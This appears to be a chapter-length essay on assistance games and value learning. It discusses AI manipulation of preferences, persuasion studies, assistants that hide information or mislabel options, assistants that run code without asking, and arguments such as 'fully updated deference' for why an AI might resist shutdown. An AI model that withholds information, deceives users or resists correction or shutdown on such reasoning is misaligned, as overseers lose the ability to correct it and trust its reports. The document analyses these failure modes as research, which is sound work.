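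Someone might accept Bob's conversion because, if the ratings are right, he gains 400 as a believer and loses only 100 beforehand. Carroll and colleagues answer that this treats ratings from two different states of mind as if they measured the same thing. If Bob in his natural state rated conversion at −1,000 instead, the five-day plan would be worth −600 and the system would not convert him. Bob the believer could then raise his own ratings to reverse the decision, and this could continue indefinitely.

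A designer could also make θ part of the state of the world and return to a single reward function, but would still have to choose which version of Bob rates each day.

### Three replies and a piano tutor

Another of their examples has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired, but once she has energy she wants to be nudged. Many people would think better of the trainer than of the system that converts Bob. A rule based only on the ratings and how they change must treat the two cases the same, so any reply has to use some other information.

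Suppose a machine tutor gives Nadia ten piano lessons. She wants to play film tunes, and rates a film-tune lesson at +2 and a jazz lesson at −1. After three jazz lessons, she would love jazz and rate a jazz lesson at +5 and a film-tune lesson at +1. A second tutor could instead get her hooked on easy drills that constantly praise her, and her ratings would change in the same way. Scored by her ratings at the time of each lesson, ten lessons of either kind total 3 × (−1) + 7 × 5 = 32, compared with 20 for film tunes, so the first tutor would teach jazz and the second would teach drills.

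One reply is to judge the lessons by Nadia's *initial preferences*. Ten film-tune lessons then score 20 and ten jazz lessons score −10, so the tutor sticks to film tunes. This stops the drills, but it also stops a good teacher from showing her anything she doesn't already like. Requiring approval from both versions of Nadia allows a little more. Her original self rates a course with k jazz lessons at 20 − 3k, which beats having no lessons as long as k is 6 or less. Her later self approves of any mixture, so the tutor can teach up to six jazz lessons, but the rule also allows six lessons of drills.

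Another reply appeals to Nadia's *preferences about how her preferences should change*. She might say that she wants to discover new music but doesn't want to depend on a tutor's praise. Those preferences permit the jazz and forbid the drills, which neither of the previous rules could do. The model can't represent such preferences directly, because its reward functions rate events and not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding them to the model.

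But preferences about change can also change. A persuasive tutor could convince Nadia that everyone depends on praise. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions concern how much authority her earlier wishes should have, so the designer still has to decide which one the assistant should follow.

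The most ambitious reply is to ask what Nadia *would endorse on reflection*, if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Carroll and colleagues trace this idea to the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" and to a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its verdict on the drills is the most convincing, since Nadia would probably object to them once she understood how they worked.

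But nobody can put Nadia into that state and ask her, so the tutor has to rely on its own model of an ideally reflective Nadia. The real Nadia can't easily correct that model, because the tutor can attribute her objections to a lack of reflection. Reflection also seems better at ruling out bad influences than at choosing between good ones. If the tutor had taught her to love folk music instead, she might have endorsed that just as warmly. The problem in Derek's case also remains, since pursuing what one version of a person wants can turn him into somebody else.

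Nadia's choices would look the same, film tunes at first and jazz later, whether her tastes changed or she discovered that she already liked jazz. A defender of the standard model might say that she discovered it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models a person of this kind, who learns what she likes by trying things. The tutor then only gives her experience, and θ can stay fixed. But a designer who assumes that every new taste is a discovery will also count her craving for praise as one.

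### How well machines can already persuade

Current AI systems can change people's opinions in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in their ratings with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

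| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

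The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to human length and speed. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally persuasive, which is more worrying for anyone relying on people to notice bad influence.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

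Persuading someone once may not lastingly change what she wants. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one. The shifts that lasted may reflect new beliefs about a policy rather than new values. Because the researchers instructed the AIs to persuade, the experiments measure how well AIs can persuade, not whether an assistant would choose to.

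The system still has an incentive to manipulate someone even when the effect fades. Bob stops believing as soon as the system shows him nothing, but the system still benefits from converting him because it can reach him every day. An assistant that someone talks to daily would have the same opportunity. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

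## When the assistant knows things the person does not

An assistant can influence a person by choosing what she sees, without persuading her of anything. CIRL excludes this because θ is the only hidden information. But if a robot reads the bill in Ruth's pile before she does, it can decide whether to put it on top.

One might expect an assistant that shares her goal never to keep anything from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that it sometimes must. A *partially observable assistance game* keeps the fixed θ and shared reward of CIRL but gives each player a separate and possibly incomplete view of the world. After each step, the rule

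$$O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$$

gives the probability that the person observes $o^H$ and the assistant observes $o^A$. This probability depends on the assistant's action $a^A$, so the assistant can affect what she observes.

### Showing the person less

To say exactly what withholding means, Emmons and colleagues compare signals. A signal $\hat{x}$ is *at most as informative* as a signal x if someone who sees only x could produce $\hat{x}$ from it by a fixed procedure F, possibly with some randomness, whatever the true state s is:

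$$\hat{P}(\hat{x} \mid s) = \sum_x F(\hat{x} \mid x)\, P(x \mid s) \quad \text{for every } s$$

A forecast of "sun", "cloud" or "rain" is more informative than one of "dry" or "wet", because people can work out "dry" or "wet" from it but can't work out "sun" from "dry".

An action is *observation interference* if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a strictly more informative signal. For example, a robot interferes if it reads Ruth's post aloud but skips the bill. The definition doesn't cover shredding the bill, because that changes the world.

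Often the best assistant has no reason to interfere with what the person sees. Suppose it tries to install software on a remote computer where logging is off by default, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation succeeded, for an expected value of 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas training on human ratings can reward a system for hiding them. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere, as long as the person responds optimally.

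### Hiding the options that don't work

In the paper's main example, a programmer asks the assistant on her computer which versions of CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips, she can install. Ten versions exist, but only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant knows which versions are compatible and she doesn't, but it can help only by removing versions from the list she sees. Installing an available version that works is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

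Suppose six versions are available and two of them work. A person who picks at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time, but she always succeeds if the assistant first removes the four that don't work. Each removal counts as interference, yet every optimal strategy for the pair involves some interference. She doesn't need to know about the filtering, because she only has to pick from the list she sees.

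However, she may then believe that only two versions are available. If she later wants one of the others for a different machine, she won't know to look for it. The example ends after a single installation, so the calculation doesn't include this loss.

### Staging a choice to learn her preferences

An assistant can also interfere to find out what a person wants. In another of the paper's examples, a researcher chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose a computer for her next job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of processor. Both computers available today are CPU machines, with different brands of processor. The right brand is worth 1 today, and the right kind of machine will be worth 10 later.

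If the assistant shows her the true options, she picks her favourite brand and earns 1. Her choice reveals nothing about GPUs, so the assistant has to guess later. Guessing earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant instead labels one machine as a GPU machine, her choice reveals which kind she prefers. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the assistant earns the full 10 later, for a total of 10.5.

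Most people would call this lying. The pair could also get 10.5 honestly if she used today's choice as a code, picking the first machine to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU". Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because she would have to agree on the code in advance and ignore her preference between the two machines.

The assistant could also use honest labels and just ask her. This would earn 11 minus the bother of answering, so the trick is better only if that bother exceeds 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking becomes cumbersome when an assistant has many decisions to make. This seems a weak reason to mislead her, because if her preference for GPUs is stable, one answer would settle many of those decisions. They also prove that neither the trick nor the code is necessary if both players can send each other messages freely.

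### Keeping a choice simple

Because people make mistakes, the assistant has a reason to withhold information even when neither player has a secret. Suppose a person must run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. She makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

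| What she reads | What she believes is at stake | Chance that she picks the worse setting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 1 | 27% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The manual averages 3.86 over the two cases, slightly less than the summary. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as long and easy to misread, but its length doesn't affect the calculation. The summary helps because it keeps her from learning that some of her choices hardly matter. If she knew, she would make those choices carelessly.

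This advantage is small, and it reverses for people who make many more mistakes. At β = 0.1, the manual is worth about 2.60 and the summary about 2.39, because someone that unreliable chooses well only when she can see a large difference between options, and the manual sometimes shows her one. An assistant can't assume that the people who err most should be given the least detail.

### Comparing whole policies

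A standard theorem in decision theory states that free information never makes a rational person worse off on average. The CUDA example seems to contradict this, since the programmer does better with a shorter list. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. If the programmer knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work, she can learn from the short list which versions are both available and compatible, but from the full list only which are available. She couldn't work out either list from the other, so the filtering policy doesn't count as interference by this standard.

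They prove that every partially observable assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies with no interference at this level. If an optimal assistant withholds something, we can replace its policy with a more informative one that has the same effects on the world. The person can ignore the extra information and act as she did before, so the reward stays the same. Repeating this replacement might never end, because there might always be a more informative policy, so the proof uses the optimal policy that leaves her least uncertain about the state of the world.

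This theorem assumes that the person chooses her best response, so it doesn't apply to the careless reader of the manual, who makes her mistakes whatever policy the assistant follows.

Plain messages can also remove the need for filtering. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has observed, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions, and she can take what she sees at face value. The CUDA assistant would show her the full list and mark the versions that work. Emmons and colleagues warn that this result assumes messages take no effort and are perfectly understood. In practice, messages take time to read, and people and machines sometimes misunderstand each other. Both problems are likely to get worse as the assistant's lead in knowledge grows.

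### How private knowledge strengthens the incentive

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulated shopping game. Each of five products has two random scores between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees the first score of every product. The assistant sees the second score of some products and can hide products before she chooses. For any given number of hidden products, the assistant does best by hiding those with the lowest second scores, counting any score it can't see as 0.5. Hiding a product lets the assistant's knowledge of it influence her choice, but prevents her from using her own knowledge of that product.

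They ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting. An assistant with no private scores did worse with every product it hid. As it saw more scores, hiding more products became worthwhile, though only up to a point. Exact averages for some simple cases show the same pattern:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no scores, careful person | Assistant sees all five scores, careful person | Assistant sees all five scores, person picks at random |
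|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Here a careful person always picks the product with the highest score she can see. An assistant that knows all five of the second scores should hide two or three products from her. If she picks at random, it should hide all but one, making the choice for her. The simulation gave the same result for highly unreliable people. But if the assistant could tell a careful person the five scores it knows, she would average about 1.48, more than it can achieve by hiding products.

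### Knowing what the assistant would hide

Withholding information doesn't have to leave the person with false beliefs. Emmons and colleagues prove that if she knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy, she can form *calibrated* beliefs, meaning that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Interference then makes her less certain but not systematically wrong, so they don't call it deception.

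Suppose Ruth's boiler develops a fault in 20% of weeks. Three-quarters of these faults are minor, and her robot fixes them and reports only the serious ones. If Ruth knows this, she can work out that the chance of a minor fault in a week without a report is 0.15 / 0.95 ≈ 16%. If she thinks the robot reports every fault, she puts that chance at zero.

It is hard to see how the person could know the policy of a far more capable assistant. The policy covers every possible history of observations, including many she couldn't make or understand. To interpret the assistant's silence, she has to work out what it would have said after each of those histories, which may require much of the ability she lacks.

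A person who knows that the assistant shares her goal may still be unable to work out its policy. Finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard, so no method can be fast in every case, and a game may have several optimal pairs that use different conventions. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, she also needs to know its rule for changing it.

Emmons and colleagues point out that she only needs calibrated probabilities for the policies the assistant might be following for her beliefs about the world to be calibrated too. She might get these probabilities from the assistant's track record if it is a familiar type. A new and much more capable assistant has no such record, and its behaviour on easier tasks may be a poor guide to what it does when nobody can check.

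She might also know a simple rule that the assistant follows, but not its whole policy. In a realistic version of the CUDA example, checking compatibility would be complicated, but deciding to hide an incompatible version would be easy. The programmer can understand the rule "hide what doesn't work", but she can't tell whether the hidden versions really don't work. The rule is therefore useful to her only if she already trusts the assistant to apply it honestly and competently.

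### Running the code without asking

Private knowledge also affects whether an assistant lets a person stop it. In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each player private information and finds that the best assistant sometimes acts without letting the person stop it, even when she is perfectly rational.

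In the main example, a person wants to delete some files, and her assistant has code to delete them. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
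| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. She can't tell which kind it has, so she refuses on version 1.0, where approving is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and approves on version 2.0, where approving is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The pair averages 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the unique optimum. The assistant doesn't ask her about legacy code because on version 1.0 she would block useful code for fear of a crash.

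Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without losing anything if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and that it never needs to ask if she knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. The second case would include an assistant that had learned everything she knew, including what she wanted.

With full communication, the assistant can either always ask or never ask. If it tells her which code it has, it can always ask, and she approves only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If she instead tells it which version she has, it can always decide alone. The average payoff is still 2, but she doesn't make the decision.

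### When better information reduces deference

Between these extremes, a better-informed person may be consulted less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of her version number, she approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The assistant does best by asking about both kinds of code, and the pair averages 1.

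If she can see the full version number, she also approves on version 1.1, where code B gains more than code A loses. Asking her about code A no longer prevents the loss of 2 on version 1.1, but it still blocks the gain of 1 on version 1.0. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking, and the average rises to 4/3.

Giving the assistant *less* information can also make it ask less often. Both effects occur even when the person ignores what the assistant's question reveals about its knowledge. Garber and colleagues find that extra information can even lower the average payoff when the person ignores this.

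### Why a few words can be worse than none

A designer might hope that an assistant would ask more often if it could explain its request. Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can have the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant has one of three kinds of code, the person has one of four computers, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

| Her computer | Code A | Code B | Code C |
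|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

These payoffs are rescaled from an example in the full version of the paper by Garber and colleagues, with one value raised slightly to break a tie between two of the strategies.

| What the assistant can say | Its best strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask about all three kinds of code | 5.00 |
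| One of two words | Use the words for A and B, and run C without asking | 6.58 |
| One of three words | Name the code and always ask | 6.92 |

An assistant that can ask for approval but can't say what it wants to run should always ask, and she should approve only on computer 4, where everything works. An assistant with two words should use one for A and the other for B, since each does serious damage on a computer where the other works. It should run C without asking. If it also asked about C, it would have to reuse one of those words, so she would know less about what she was approving, and the average would be 6.50.

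The assistant's decision to ask also gives the person information. In the file-deletion example, the person can infer from being asked that the code is modern. Giving the assistant a second word changes which messages are most useful, and the best set may involve fewer questions. In the general version of the example, C can come up almost every time, in which case one extra word turns an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does.

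### Good and bad reasons look alike

All these assistants withhold information or act alone for the person's benefit. The best pair of policies earns at least as much as any pair in which the assistant shows her everything and always asks. Garber and colleagues also prove that better information or more ways to communicate never lower the average payoff of the best pair.

These guarantees assume that the pair plays optimally and that the payoff captures what she wants. A trained assistant may not find the optimal policy. Garber and colleagues point out that payoff functions often can't represent everything a person cares about, in which case avoiding shutdown to earn a higher payoff may be bad. They leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

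An outside observer can't see the assistant's goal or its private information. She sees only that it removed four versions from a list or ran some code without asking, which an assistant with goals of its own might also do. Suppose 5% of assistants are misaligned in this way. If helpful assistants never hid anything, catching an assistant hiding something would prove that it was misaligned. But if helpful assistants hide something in 30% of sessions and misaligned ones in 60%, catching one raises the probability that it is misaligned only from 5% to about 10%.

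Designers could make such behaviour a clear warning sign again by forbidding assistants to hide anything or act without permission. How much this rule lowers the average depends on how well the assistant can explain itself. In the file-deletion example, the average falls from 1.75 to 1 if the assistant can't say which code it has. If it can, nothing is lost, because the pair earns the maximum of 2 while the assistant always asks. Emmons and colleagues suggest a milder approach, in which the assistant tells the user when it is withholding something and lets the user override it.

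Both remedies work best when the person can understand the assistant's explanations and check them, which becomes harder as the gap in knowledge grows. For example, a misaligned assistant could tell the owner of a version 1.0 system that a piece of modern code was legacy code. She would approve the code, and it would crash her computer.

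## A wrong model of the person and the end of learning

The assistants that hid CUDA versions or ran legacy code without asking had a correct model of the person they were helping. A real assistant's model will be wrong somewhere. Evidence corrects some errors but makes others worse, because the assistant interprets everything it sees using its mistaken assumption.

### Twenty evenings

Suppose Ruth would rather spend her evenings reading, but she finds her phone hard to resist and picks it up on 14 evenings out of 20. Her robot must decide whether to leave the phone or a book beside her chair. It starts with even odds on whether she values the phone or reading more, and under its model of her, she does what she values more on 80% of evenings.

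Under that model, an evening on the phone is four times as likely if she values the phone (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds for the phone by 4. An evening of reading divides them by 4. Fourteen of one and six of the other leave a net eight multiplications, and 4⁸ is 65,536. If she keeps to the same proportions, the odds after n evenings are $4^{0.4n}$:

| Evenings observed | Odds that Ruth values the phone more |
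|---|---|
| 5 | 16 to 1 |
| 10 | 256 to 1 |
| 20 | 65,536 to 1 |
| 40 | about 4.3 billion to 1 |

The robot's only error is in its model of the human. It gave the truth a prior probability of one half, its arithmetic is correct, and the data are accurate. A Bayesian learner with a wrong model settles on whichever theory's predictions are closest to what happens. Here one theory predicts the phone on 80% of evenings and the other on 20%, and the observed rate of 70% is much closer to 80%.

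Ruth could tell the robot that she'd rather read. If the robot treats such statements as 99% reliable, hearing one after five evenings moves the odds from 16 to 1 for the phone to about 6 to 1 for reading. After twenty evenings, one statement still leaves the odds at 662 to 1 for the phone, and she would have to say it three times before the robot considered reading more likely. After 200 evenings, she would have to say it 25 times, even if the robot treated each repetition as fresh evidence.

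An AI with a wrong model of a person might not learn from what she tells it. In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave imagined an AI that is convinced a person loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that she has a bias against admitting her plain tastes.

A capable robot could notice that its model is failing and still not correct its mistake about Ruth. If she did value the phone, the robot would expect 16 phone evenings in 20 and would see 14 or fewer about one time in five, so 14 would not look wrong. Over 200 evenings, the probability of 140 or fewer would be below one in a thousand, and a robot that tests its own predictions would look for a better model. The easiest repair is to assume that people do what they value on 70% of evenings instead of 80%, which fits the data perfectly but leaves the robot still believing that Ruth values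 the phone.

### Behaviour that fits several explanations

What the robot needs is a model of how strongly the phone pulls on people who would rather read. Its conclusion from the same twenty evenings depends almost entirely on that assumption:

| What the robot assumes | Chance of phone if she values the phone | Chance of phone if she values reading | Odds after 20 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| She usually does what she values | 0.8 | 0.2 | 65,536 to 1 for the phone |
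| Phones are hard to resist | 0.9 | 0.7 | 22 to 1 for reading |
| Either of the above, equally likely | 0.8 or 0.9 | 0.2 or 0.7 | 1.6 to 1 for reading |
| Her values make no difference to how often she picks it up | 0.7 | 0.7 | Even |

This is why a known irrationality does little harm while an unknown one can do a lot. A robot whose model of the person includes the pull of the phone learns more slowly, because each evening gives it less evidence, but it learns the right thing. A robot that is unsure which model is right stays close to undecided, so it has a reason to ask. Replying to a comment on her post with Gleave, Freedman favoured designs of this last kind, which consider several human models. She thought it impossible to remove every error from a human model without simulating whole human minds.

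The bottom row shows a limit of considering several models. Ruth's behavior matches the prediction exactly whichever she values, so observing her for a thousand more evenings would not change the odds from the prior.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, showed that this problem is general. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. The robot sees only the policy π = p(R). Now define another planner by p′(R) = p(−R). Then

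$$p'(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the data fit a person who wants the exact opposite and gets everything backwards equally well. Discussing this with Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, Shah agreed that behaviour alone can't distinguish someone who acts perfectly on one reward function from someone who acts as badly as possible on its negative.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behaviour doesn't reveal what she wants, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. A few extra lines turn a program that reproduces Ruth's behaviour into the explanation "she wants to do exactly what she does, and she succeeds". One more minus sign gives the reverse, in which she wants the opposite and always fails. The true explanation has to state both what she wants and how she falls short of it, which probably takes a longer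 program. They concluded that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

Shah and three colleagues tested the problem in work published in 2019, which he discussed with Filan. They trained a neural network as the planner, fitting it and a reward function jointly to the behaviour of simulated people. With no further assumptions, the planner and reward function together reproduced the behaviour, but optimising the inferred reward function earned roughly zero on average, about the same as optimising a random one.

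Both remedies assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. The first also assumes that her planning is close to optimal, so the network starts out as a perfect planner and training adjusts it only as much as needed to fit her behaviour. The second also assumes that the researchers already know what she wanted in some of the tasks. The network learns her biases from those tasks, then uses the biases to infer what she wanted in the rest.

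To apply the second remedy to Ruth, the robot would need a set of evenings on which it knew that she meant to read. If she picked up the phone on 70% of them, the robot could use that rate to estimate the phone's pull. Such evenings are hard to find, because the robot must learn her wishes from some source other than its own inference. Filan mentioned a trick that economists use in experiments, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of the prize, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility.

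Assuming she is close to optimal would not prevent the robot's mistake in this case. A perfect planner who valued reading would read every evening, so the smallest adjustment that explains 14 evenings on the phone is to conclude that she values the phone.

Shah told Filan that he had since become more sympathetic to the plain Boltzmann model. A useful model has to give every action a reasonable probability and give better actions a higher one, and the Boltzmann model does both. But he expected it to go wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. The model treats mistakes as random, and random mistakes are unlikely to all go the same way, so a system using it would infer that people wanted the result.

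His example of a repeated mistake is someone who prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30 days, but when day 30 arrives, takes the one chocolate rather than wait a day for two. Nobody who discounts each day of delay by a constant factor would make both choices. A robot that assumes a constant factor therefore has to conclude, wrongly, that chocolate became more valuable to her on day 30.

### How large an error inference can absorb

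Some errors in the human model are harmless. Suppose Ruth picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 infers that tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee, and a robot that assumes β = 0.5 infers that it is worth 2 more, but both bring her tea. A wrong β matters only when the robot must compare tea with something whose value it learned another way.

Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), worked out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of three standard models, including the Boltzmann model, before the inferred reward function is wrong. Their 2024 follow-up measured the size of the resulting errors and covered wrong parameter values, such as a wrong discount factor. They concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

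A small error in the assumed discount rate can cause a large error in the inferred value of a delayed reward. Suppose Ruth is only just willing to give up an evening on the phone, worth 1, for a language lesson that pays off 60 days later. If she discounts by 5% a day, the payoff must be worth 1 / 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 21.7 on the day it arrives. A robot that assumes 1% a day infers 1 / 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 1.8, so it would cancel the payoff in exchange for anything worth 2 on that same day.

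*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that someone could construct tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

Rare mistakes can cause large errors in the reward the robot infers. Suppose losing her photo collection would be worth −20 to Ruth and keeping it is worth 0. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that she would delete it about once in 485 million opportunities. If she instead presses the wrong button once in a thousand, the robot infers that losing the photos is worth about −6.9, and it would infer the same if the true value were −100. The error in the reward can therefore be arbitrarily large even when the model's predictions are off by only a tenth of a percentage point. If the robot is offered a clean-up that is worth 1 but has a 10% chance of deleting the photos,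 it calculates an expected value of 1 − 0.69 = +0.31 and goes ahead, although with the true value of −20 the result is 1 − 2 = −1.

The good result gives conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. The main condition is that the likelihood of the observed behaviour falls steeply enough as θ moves away from its best-fitting value. The photo example violates this condition because she would practically never delete the photos whether θ was −20 or −100, so her behaviour barely distinguishes the two values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also tested their results in control tasks with simulated and human data, and they consider the good result arguably the more important.

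I find that plausible for everyday choices, where people reveal their preferences by choosing often between similar options. It is much less reassuring about disasters, which people almost never choose and which matter most when a machine is powerful.

### Commands that carry no information

An error in the set of reward functions can be as damaging as one in the human model. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes cases in which such an error removes a machine's reason to obey a shutdown command.

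Suppose that, in the example of Ruth's papers, the programmer left out "keep" and the robot considers only two possibilities: a strong wish for a clear table, which makes recycling worth +10, and a mild one, which makes it worth +2. When Ruth orders the robot to stop, it can conclude that her wish is probably mild. However often she repeats the order, the robot will still estimate that recycling is worth at least 2, because a weighted average of 10 and 2 can't fall below 2.

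Carey argued that obedience to shutdown commands should rest on weaker assumptions than the correctness of an entire prior and reward function, for instance that one small, verified module works as intended. According to Gleave, the researchers who proposed CIRL never believed it solved the problem under the conditions Carey described.

### The argument from fully updated deference

Carey's cases start with a specific mistake, but Yudkowsky has argued that deference based on uncertainty would disappear in any sufficiently advanced machine, a problem he calls *fully updated deference*. The blogger Scott Alexander reconstructed the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

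In Alexander's example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. Suppose the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, and people left to themselves would achieve a fraction c of that value.

| What the AI could do | Expected value |
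|---|---|
| Pick red paperclips or yellow staples | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to people | 100c |
| Stay on, find out which is right, then make it | 100 minus the loss from delay |

If the AI considers only the first three options, it should shut down whenever c is above one half. With n equally likely theories left, the threshold drops to 1/n, so a machine with many theories should defer even to people who are much worse at getting things done. The fourth option, finding out which theory is right, undermines this hopeful case for uncertainty. If finding out loses only 5, staying on is worth 95, and the AI should shut down only if people would achieve more than 95% of what it could. Alexander summarised the argument as a dialogue in which the AI asks people for their favourite colour, thanks them, kills them all and fills the universe with paperclips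 in that colour.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

- The machine can learn from people without obeying them, by watching them and asking questions.
- At some point, no observation it could make would improve its plans by more than the observation would lose. A correction is then worth nothing to it.
- It then acts on its average reward function, just as a machine with a fixed objective would. If that average is wrong, the error is permanent.
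- A machine that foresees all this has a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can still act later.

Russell objected to the second step, arguing that an assistant converges on an answer only gradually, and that until then it acts cautiously, asks permission and observes more. Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its uncertainty, which can happen long before it is certain.

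The bottom row of the phone table has this form. If the robot had started at 3 to 1 for the phone, with a model in which readers and phone lovers behave alike, it would stay at 3 to 1 forever. It would assign a 25% chance to being wrong and still keep leaving the phone by the chair, because observing more evenings would not change its odds. Only a different kind of evidence, such as Ruth's own account, could change them, and the robot would then need a correct model of how her words relate to her wishes.

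Yudkowsky argues that the machine would treat a shutdown attempt as one more piece of evidence, update on it, and trust the result, rather than take the attempt as a warning that its reasoning has gone wrong. To give way, it would have to believe that its conclusions will be wrong even after it takes that very belief into account. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the fatal one.

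Designers also can't preserve deference by making the machine believe that it can't learn any more from people. The machine has reason to defer only if it thinks that what people do is closely related to what is right, and in that case it can still learn from what they do.

*Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* splits the task into learning what people want and being built to pursue it. The learning is the easy part, since even a permanently misaligned machine would find the knowledge useful, for example to fool people into thinking it was on their side. The hard part is the fixed procedure that picks out, from everything the machine knows about the world, what it should maximise. A machine could know that Ruth wishes she read more and still have a procedure that counts only what she picks up.

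### Which steps need a large capability gap

The argument is usually about superintelligence, but parts of it apply to a household robot.

| Step | Does it need a large capability gap? |
|---|---|
| The machine becomes confident | No. Twenty evenings were enough |
| Correction becomes worthless to it | No. This follows from its own probabilities |
| It expects to do better than people would | Yes, unless it expects people to pursue a different goal |
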